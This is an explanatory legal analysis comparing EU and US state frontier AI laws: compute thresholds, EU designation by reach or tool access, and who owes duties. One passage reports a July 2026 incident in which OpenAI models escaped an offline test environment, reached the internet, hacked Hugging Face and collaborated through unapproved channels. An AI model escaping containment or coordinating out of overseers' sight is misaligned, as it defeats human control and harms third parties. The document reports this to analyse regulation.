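# What EU and US frontier AI laws assess: the model, the system or the developer

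## The laws compared and the objects they regulate

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. They aim to prevent very large-scale harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design, or a cyberattack that a model carried out without human direction. The European Union adopted its rules in 2024 as Chapter V of the AI Act. In the US, California followed with SB 53, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. Each of the four laws applies to a company mainly because it has trained a model with a very large amount of computation. It is harder to determine what the company must then examine. The unit of assessment, meaning the thing a law requires someone to evaluate, may be one version of a model, the model with all its versions, a product, a company, or several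 of these together.

### What there is to assess in one product

A coding agent is a program that takes a task in ordinary language, writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. It uses a model, the trained network that turns input into output. The vendor adds written instructions, a command line, access to the customer's files, filters that block some requests, and perhaps a web connection. A customer might run thirty of these agents at once, with one dividing up the work, others writing or testing the code, and a few running on a different company's model.

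An evaluator could test a single model version, such as the network a vendor released in March, with the fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of examples) and safeguards it had then. The findings would be precise, but they would soon be out of date if the vendor released an altered version in May. Assessing all versions together as one model would avoid repeating the work, but it would require assuming that the versions behave alike in the respects that matter.

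The AI system is the model together with the software, tools, interface and instructions through which people use it. Findings about the system may differ considerably from findings about the model alone. A model behind a chat window can describe how to break into a server, but with a command line and a live connection it can attempt the break-in.

To assess the developer, an evaluator would read the company's safety procedures, check how it protects the model weights (the numbers that make up the network) and find out who has the authority to stop a release. That work could uncover a careless company, but it would not establish what the March version can do.

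The last thing to consider is the thirty agents as a group. One agent might find a password and write it to a shared log, where another agent with permission to reach the server could find and use it. Testing the two agents separately could easily miss this.

People examining the same event have focused on different units. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", which is a fault in the models' surroundings. Bonta himself blamed OpenAI's internal culture, which is a fault in the developer. OpenAI's own account drew attention to agents that "collaborate through unapproved channels", which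 concerns the agents as a group. The three explanations are compatible, but an assessor required to examine only one of these things might never examine the other two.

### Model against system

The AI Act explicitly distinguishes models from systems. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes models as essential components of AI systems that become systems only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The Act has separate rules for the two. Its heaviest duties for systems depend on use, so software for screening job applicants carries obligations that a spelling checker does not. Chapter V applies to general-purpose models whatever their eventual use. The coding agent is therefore an AI system under one part of the Act and contains a model that falls under another.

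The American statutes have no such pair of definitions. California's law, as reproduced in the online archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This wording is close to the AI Act's definition of an AI *system*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same sentence. Read alone, the sentence could cover the whole coding agent, including its command line and instructions.

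Other provisions of SB 53 suggest a narrower reading, on which the model is the network. A frontier model is a kind of foundation model, which has to be "trained on a broad data set", and a command line is not trained. To "deploy" a frontier model includes making it available for "combination with other software", a phrase that makes little sense unless the model is separate from that software. The definition of catastrophic risk likewise has an exception for some harms that a model causes in combination with other software. The narrower reading fits the statute better, but a lawyer could still cite SB 53's text to argue that tools and scaffolding belong to the "model". The AI Act's text would not support that argument.

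Legislators have to choose what to regulate because people must be able to identify it before a duty falls due. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, taking into account whether a person can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how complicated it is to tell, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A training run does fairly well on all three counts, since the developer plans its size in advance and one company usually controls it. Systems do worse because a single model may be used in thousands of products, most of them built by firms that had no part in training it, and each new tool arguably makes a new system. A group of agents may also span several companies and last only an afternoon.

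The objects with more of these practical advantages tend to be further from the harm. The network is the easiest object to define, but it harms no one while it is stored on a disk. The danger comes from access, permissions and other software for the model to act on.

### Four questions with separate answers

No law has to use one unit throughout. Each of the four answers several questions, and a compliance officer meets them in roughly this order:

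- What triggers the law?
- Who owes the duties?
- What must that person assess?
- How does the law count harm?

SB 53 regulates different objects in different provisions. The computing power used to train a single model determines whether the law applies. The duties fall on the person who trained that model, and the heavier ones depend on the annual revenue of the whole corporate group. A large developer must publish a framework, a standing document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. It must summarise its risk assessments whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. It must also send the state periodic summaries of any assessment of the risk from using its models inside the company. The threshold for harm applies to a single incident involving a frontier model, which must kill or seriously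 injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

A model thus triggers SB 53, but the law's duties fall on companies. Neither fact settles what a developer has to test. The same is true of Chapter V of the AI Act, which is also triggered by a model and places its duties on the provider, the company that places the model on the EU market. Chapter V's measure of harm is looser than the American one because it defines systemic risk as large-scale risk from the most advanced models, with no fixed number of deaths or sum of money.

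A law can leave a gap when it uses different units for different purposes. For example, if it counts the harm from an incident but requires assessments model by model, the vendor of the coding agent could complete every assessment without examining thirty agents working together, even though an incident might result from their combined actions. Whether any of the four laws closes this gap depends on the details of its assessment duties and, for the EU, also on guidance outside the Act.

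### Dates, regulators and status

Chapter V of the AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission supervises these providers through its AI Office and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Article 53 requires all providers to document their models and comply with copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of the top class of model, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, to assess and reduce that risk.

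The Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary document explains them in more detail. Independent experts drafted the document, which was published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). It has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that adherence is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission has also issued guidelines on the key concepts ("the Guidelines").

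A company that declines to sign the code of practice has the same duties under the Act but must prove compliance by other means, which the Commission expects to involve more paperwork and less legal certainty. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. The safety chapter affects fewer companies than the list suggests, because it matters only to providers with a model in the top class, and many of the signatories are small firms or business-software companies.

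California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces the penalties. The successive bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them. California's best-known action against a frontier developer so far, Bonta's suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, appears to rest on older law. The Los Angeles Times reported that the grounds were public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices.

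Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amended version, which replaced most of the original text with wording from California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the US law firm Cooley, compares the two versions and shows how much the object of the law changed. The original prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", so applying it meant judging a particular model. The amended Act drops this prohibition and the annual audit requirement, and relies on published documents and reports to the state.

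New York added some provisions that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can make rules under it. Cooley notes that no Californian agency has a comparable power, so this difference may matter later. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement giving their ownership and contact details before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model passes to someone else, so even a register of companies depends partly on what happens to a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

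Illinois was the third state to act. Its General Assembly sent SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, to the governor on 26 June 2026, and he signed it in July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin only on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the law in consultation with the attorney general, who enforces penalties on the same scale as New York's. The definitions closely follow those of the other two states. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor examines the developer's compliance, so the audit assesses the company.

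As of 2 December 2026, no federal statute overrides these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts so far as an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The House bill closest to the subject, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form have barred new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the bill's Democratic co-author is rewriting it to displace only less stringent state laws, and that her Republican partner on the bill has not yet agreed.

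| Law | Trigger | Duty-holder |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | A general-purpose AI model on the EU market; for the systemic-risk duties, training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) or designation by the Commission | The provider of the model |
| California SB 53 | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The frontier developer, with further duties for large frontier developers |
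| New York RAISE Act | The same compute threshold, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The frontier developer, with further duties for large frontier developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same compute threshold | The frontier developer, with further duties for large frontier developers |

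## Whether a model is covered by its training compute

All four laws begin with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU has two thresholds, 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and 10^25 for systemic risk, while the three American states use only 10^26. The European and American rules also differ on which operations to count, and this can determine whether a model near a threshold exceeds it.

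### The two European thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many different tasks competently. Neither is easy to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, including speech and computer code, or turn text into images or video. The Commission started from recital 98 of the Act, which treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from a large amount of data. It then estimated the training compute of eight models with very roughly a billion parameters at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

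Where the test gives the wrong answer, a model is classified by what it can do. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP and generates text. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is a general-purpose model because it can perform a wide enough range of tasks.

The second threshold separates ordinary general-purpose models from those with systemic risk. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk.

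A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The deadline can therefore fall before training ends. Developers have to reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must send the notice. If not, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute while the model is in development or use. The notice includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider reached it.

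### What the European count includes

For the 10^23 test, a provider counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. The total for the 10^25 test is broader and generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. An annex to the Guidelines classifies the main cases.

| Counted towards 10^25 | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
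| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the models whose weights the provider merged into this one | Training a parent model for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another |
| | Failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching the staff something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning |

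A provider must count the compute used to generate data even if it discards some of that data, so if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must include the compute for all 100. The exclusion for distillation could matter more. If a company trained a small model to imitate another developer's much larger one, the compute used to build the larger model would not count, even if the small model kept much of the larger model's ability.

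Providers may estimate the total in either of two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. With the European Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100, a common chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, half of it in use), 10,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

The other method works from the design of the model. For large language models of the standard type, the annex gives this approximation:

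compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to calculate how the parameters should change, which gives the factor of six. Whichever method the provider uses, its estimate must be accurate to within 30% in its best judgement.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if this estimate is 30% too high, the compute is well above the European threshold and well below the American one.

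### The American count

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a web page on the state's review of SB 53, gives the rule for counting towards the threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, so later work can push a model over the threshold.

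The developer in the example might use a further 7 × 10^25 operations for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run. The total would then be 1.06 × 10^26, and both the EU and state laws would cover the model, but it would exceed the state threshold by only 6%. The EU accepts an estimate that could be wrong by 30%, while the state definition includes no margin of error. With a 30% error, the true figure might lie anywhere between 7.4 × 10^25 and 1.38 × 10^26.

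California's law has no annex explaining what to count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses 2 × 10^25 more to generate private synthetic data. The European total includes both and is 1.1 × 10^26. The Californian total is uncertain because the definition lists what the count "shall include" without mentioning synthetic data, and a lawyer could argue either that the list is complete or that it is a minimum.

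New York's original Act applied to models whose training compute both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended Act has no cost threshold.

California's SB 53 can apply to a developer during training, because its definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has begun to train a model and "intends to use" enough compute. If the developer in the first example had planned both stages from the start, it would probably have been a frontier developer from the first day of training. SB 53 does not require a notice like the EU's at that point. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as focused on obligations at the deployment stage.

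### Two models in one product

A company might sell an assistant that runs on two models, one for planning a task and one for writing code. If it trained each with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, both are above the European threshold and the provider must meet the full duties for each. Neither is a frontier model under the American state laws, although their combined training compute is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The EU gets the better result here only because its threshold is lower. If two models were each trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, the product's total would exceed 10^25, but neither model would meet the presumption. The Guidelines add separate training runs together when a provider merges two models' weights into one network, but not when the provider connects separate networks with software, even if the finished product is just as capable. The state laws have no express rule on merging. A merger might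 be a "material modification" of one of the models, but it is unclear from the definition whether the other model's original training would then count.

### Contesting the European classification

A provider whose model passes the 10^25 threshold can send the Commission arguments along with its notice. The simplest argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its training compute. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose evidence must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has these capabilities. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data, expected tool use and expected context length (the amount of text it can take in at once). Tools can therefore affect the decision even though they add nothing to the compute count.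 The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send a draft decision and hear the provider. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider receives the decision, but a substantial change in the underlying facts requires a new notice. The Commission can still designate the model later.

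The Act also lets a provider argue that a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. The European Commission assesses that argument without counting the model's safeguards. It does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for exclusion, because the risks remain and someone must continue to assess and reduce them. This seems right. A filter might fail or the provider might remove it, and the duties in Article 55 require the provider to check that it works. If promising a filter were enough to avoid classification, the provider would never have those duties.

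To judge whether a model is "most advanced", the Commission compares it with its rivals at the time of notification, and it expects the standard to rise as capabilities improve. A model that would have ranked among the strongest in 2023 could fall well short three years later with the same capabilities, so a provider just above 10^25 has a better case each year that its model is not among the most advanced. The drawback is that a model's danger does not depend on its rank. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can still do so after a better model arrives, although it may add less to the overall risk once stronger models are widely available.

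### Why legislators still use the count

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It is imperfect partly because better training methods or data can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. The larger problem is that it leaves out everything that happens once the model is in use.

Inference compute is the arithmetic a model performs when it answers. Many models answer hard problems better if they can work through more steps first, and an operator can add those steps without further training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes. The 200-billion-parameter model in the first example would therefore use as much compute in operation as in its main training run once it had processed 90 trillion tokens. Inference compute does not count toward the training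 total unless the provider uses the output as private training data.

Giving a model tools or running more copies of it doesn't change its training compute either. The figure is the same whether the model is used in a chat window or has access to a command line and a company's passwords. It is also the same whether thirty or thirty thousand coding agents run on the model.

The reasons for using training compute are mostly practical. The European Commission considered it impossible to list precisely the abilities that make a model general-purpose, and it wanted a test that many companies, including small ones, could apply cheaply. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number. A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas inference compute and the number of copies depend on customers and can change daily. Outsiders find training compute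 harder to estimate because the developer has the best records of chips and running time.

### Changing the thresholds

In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the European threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Only a handful of models exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 in July 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), which cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

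Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the European threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do this through a delegated act, which lets the Commission change specified parts of a law without new legislation. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported in 2025 that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Yet Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026. If it rose to 10^26, the presumption would not apply to the model in the first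 example until its post-training was complete.

California has a fixed timetable for reviewing its law's main definitions but weaker powers to change them. The Department of Technology must report on the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of such documents, showed no report filed as of August. The department can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation.

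The statute also limits the review's purpose. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must recommend a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favours a higher threshold as the frontier advances. In its findings, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature warns that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it leaves that problem to future legislation.

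## Whether the EU can designate a model for its reach or tool access

The European Commission can place a model in the top class even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(1)(b) lets it do so for a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the tools the model can access and its number of users.

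The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists seven criteria:

- (a) the number of parameters in the model
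- (b) the quality or size of the training data set
- (c) the compute used in training, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy
- (d) the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach
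- (g) the number of registered end-users

*Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of these criteria, so the European Commission does not have to find that a model meets all seven. The first three describe the network and its training and might support designating a model just below the compute threshold. The fourth could matter for a model that is average at writing text but among the best at another task, for example designing proteins.

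Criterion (e) is the broadest. Autonomy is roughly how far the model can act without a person directing it. The Act does not define scalability, which might mean how easily an operator can run many copies of a model, or how much its results improve with more computing power. Under the first meaning, it would count towards designation if an operator could easily run thirty coding agents at once.

Tools belong to the AI system, so this criterion brings part of the system into a decision about the model. It is unclear whose tools count. If a vendor sells a coding agent with a command line, the model inside it clearly has access to one. But the vendor might sell only API access, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. If a customer then adds a command line, the vendor could argue that it belongs to the customer's system. The Commission already asks providers who contest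 their classification about "expected tool use", which suggests it would also consider tools that customers are likely to add.

Under the Annex's threshold for reach, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once it has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. This presumption satisfies only criterion (f) and does not by itself put the model in the top class. The Annex sets no equivalent threshold for end-users, so a consumer app with 20 million users and no business customers would not trigger the presumption.

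Registrations are a rough measure of use. A software company may count as one registered business user even if millions of people use the app it built on the model. People who download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on their own machines may not register with anyone.

### Whether reach is enough without advanced capabilities

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either "due to their reach" or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the definition mentions both capabilities and reach, lawyers can disagree about whether it covers a model that has reach but lacks high-impact capabilities.

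On the narrow reading, a model can present a systemic risk only if it has advanced capabilities, and reach is only one way in which the resulting risk becomes large. A mediocre model with an enormous user base might do harm, but the harm would not be a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The Commission therefore could not designate that model under Article 52(4), which covers designating a model "as presenting systemic risks". The Commission reasons similarly in the Guidelines when it lets providers above the compute threshold argue that their models lack high-impact capabilities, since systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. The Guidelines do not apply this argument to designation, but a provider contesting a designation surely would.

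The broad reading relies on the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b), which would add little if the Commission always had to prove advanced capabilities. On the narrow reading, designation would largely duplicate the first condition in Article 51, which a model already meets if it matches the most advanced ones, whatever its training compute. Designation would still help settle doubtful cases and fix the date on which the duties begin. Recital 111 also supports the broad reading, since it says a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

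The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the Guidelines, takes the broad view. It states that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. The Commission's *General FAQ*, which accompanies the Guidelines, is less explicit. It says that designation accounts for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold, but both readings allow for such models.

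Outside experts have also favoured the broad reading. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Act allows the Commission to consider reach when it classifies a model. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but does not state the Commission's position. It proposes reach as one criterion among others and does not claim that reach alone is enough. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues more generally that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category.

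The broad reading fits Article 51 better, but the clearest support for that reading is in a recital. Recitals can help to interpret an article but cannot override one, and the definition of systemic risk is in an article. A designation based only on customer numbers would therefore be open to challenge, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question.

Tool access is a safer legal ground for designation than reach because tools change what a model can do, and a model with equivalent *capabilities* qualifies on either reading. But tool access may be harder to prove. The most advanced models also have tools, so the Commission would have to compare a mediocre model with a command line to stronger models that also have one.

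### What risks come from reach

Röttger and colleagues focus mainly on bias. If a chatbot tends to argue against regulating AI, it may sway people only slightly in each conversation, but across millions of users this could affect public debate. Their other examples involve gender stereotypes, the spread of American cultural norms and misinformation about climate change. A model does not need to be especially capable to have these effects.

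The paper accepts that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. It describes the expected harm as less severe than the worst harm from advanced capabilities, but almost certainly happening already. A dangerous model can also have low reach. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners because the model can find and exploit software flaws. Criteria (f) and (g) would give little support for designating such a model.

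Even if the Commission can designate a model for its reach, the resulting duties might not suit the risk. Röttger and colleagues found that the four main types of risk in the third draft of the Code all came from advanced capabilities. Some duties, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, do little about political bias. Others were general enough to be useful. For example, a provider could include tests for bias in its report on the model. They concluded that the draft was compatible with risks from reach but gave them little emphasis.

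### A widely used model below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, 20% below the compute threshold, and sells it to 40,000 registered business users in the EU. That is four times the number needed for the presumption about reach, but the heavier duties apply only if the Commission designates the model.

The Commission might start by checking the compute estimate. If the true total were 30% above the reported figure, it would be 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and the first route would apply. If the estimate is right, the Commission could look for benchmark results close to those of the leading models, or for evidence that the model performs as well as they do when it has tools. Such evidence would support designation under both readings. If the model is clearly mediocre, only the broad reading would allow designation.

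The company has no duty to tell the Commission when it gains its 10,000th business user. Under the Guidelines, it must notify the Commission only if its model passes the compute threshold or is a large enough modification of a model with high-impact capabilities. The Commission would have to learn about the business users in some other way. Röttger and colleagues consider public signs of popularity, such as downloads and search traffic, too unreliable to show how many people use a model.

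They propose instead that companies with many users report each month how many people sent more than a set number of requests to each model, through an app or an API. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model across all the companies that offer it. They also suggest that reach should perhaps matter only when a model has millions of users, and leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

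### Five models with 9,000 business users each

Another provider offers five models, each with 9,000 registered business users in the EU. The total is 45,000, but none of the models meets the presumption, because it applies to each model separately. The total may also count some businesses more than once. If every customer uses all five models, the provider has 9,000 business customers.

The Commission could still find that one of these models has a high impact, because 10,000 is the point at which it must presume a high impact, not a minimum. It would need other evidence, such as the number of end-users. The case is harder when no single model has much influence but the provider's products together do. The Commission can amend the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act (European Commission, *Article 52*). It might lower the figure or change how providers count users, but the article would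 still only allow it to designate a model, not the provider.

The answer also depends on whether the five models count as separate. If the provider developed all of them from one large pre-training run, the Commission would generally treat them as one model. That model would meet the presumption if at least 10,000 different businesses used it. Röttger and colleagues appear to define a model more narrowly, since their example is a dated release of GPT-4o.

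The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, avoids this problem by counting the users of a service, regardless of how many models answer their queries. In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

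Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* explains that OpenAI must now assess ChatGPT's effects on elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' wellbeing. These duties overlap with the concerns about bias, so designating ChatGPT's underlying models for their reach might add little. The case would be stronger for a model that reaches the public through thousands of small products, none large enough to be designated as a service.

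### After a designation

The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. If a model passed the compute threshold and its provider failed to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, but the duties apply from the moment the model had high-impact capabilities, and the provider may be fined. In either case, the Commission must include the model on a public list and keep that list up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

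A provider whose model is designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask the European Commission to reassess it six months after the decision. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, so it cannot use this procedure only to argue that the original decision was wrong. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

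This timetable does not suit designation based on reach well. If the model with 40,000 business users lost most of them in April, the provider would still have to meet the full duties until at least September. Röttger and colleagues think that a classification based on reach would need regular review, perhaps monthly, because use can rise and fall quickly. Tools raise a different problem. A provider could stop supplying them and cite this as a new reason, but customers might then connect their own.

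### Use of the power so far

As of late October 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model under Annex XIII or that the scientific panel has issued a qualified alert. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the new panel has 60 members with two-year terms and that its work includes advising on how to classify models. The panel had held its first meeting by the time the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

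The AI Office's first formal requests for information concerned matters other than designation. It sent them on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered model safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

Preparatory work on the criteria is further along. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies, including the one on reach. Another proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities. The findings do not bind the Commission, but the Joint Research Centre (2025) expects them to inform policy under the Act.

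### No equivalent in the US state laws

The coverage tests in California, New York and Illinois include no criterion for reach or tool access. The model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would need more than twelve times as much training compute to count as a frontier model, whether it had 40,000 business users or 40 million. The $500 million revenue test comes closest to measuring commercial scale, but it only adds duties for companies that are already frontier developers.

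## Who owes the duties

Each law places its duties on a company, because a model cannot file a report or pay a fine. EU law places them on the company that puts the model on the market, while the American state laws place them on the company that trained it. These are usually, but not always, the same company.

### The provider in the EU

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A firm that hires a contractor to train a model and offers it under its own brand is the provider, whether or not it charges for the model.

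Some companies train a model and supply it only inside their own product, as the vendor of the coding agent might. Recital 97 and section 3.1 of the Guidelines treat such a model as placed on the market once the product is. The vendor would therefore owe the duties for the model as well as any duties for the agent. Without this rule, a developer could avoid Chapter V by not selling API access. The recital makes an exception for a model used only in internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

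A company that builds a product on someone else's model is normally the provider of an AI system, not of the model. The European Commission calls such companies "downstream providers", and the model's provider must give them documentation so that they understand the model. But if the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market, a company that still builds the model into a product for EU customers counts as the model's provider. If the model has systemic risk, that company must assess it, which may be difficult without help from the developer that trained it.

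### The frontier developer in the US states

In all three states, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, whether or not they sell it. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and kept it for its own research would be a frontier developer in California, but probably not a provider in the EU.

New York and Illinois define "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", so two firms that train a model jointly might count as one frontier developer. The definition covers only nongovernmental bodies, which excludes government laboratories. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges. These provisions don't settle who "trained" a model when one firm pays another to do the work, a case the European definition expressly covers.

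California's and New York's laws both refer to the computing power a developer "intends to use", but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits that phrase. A developer in Illinois could argue that the law does not apply until its training run passes 10^26 operations, but the argument is weak because the law also covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model.

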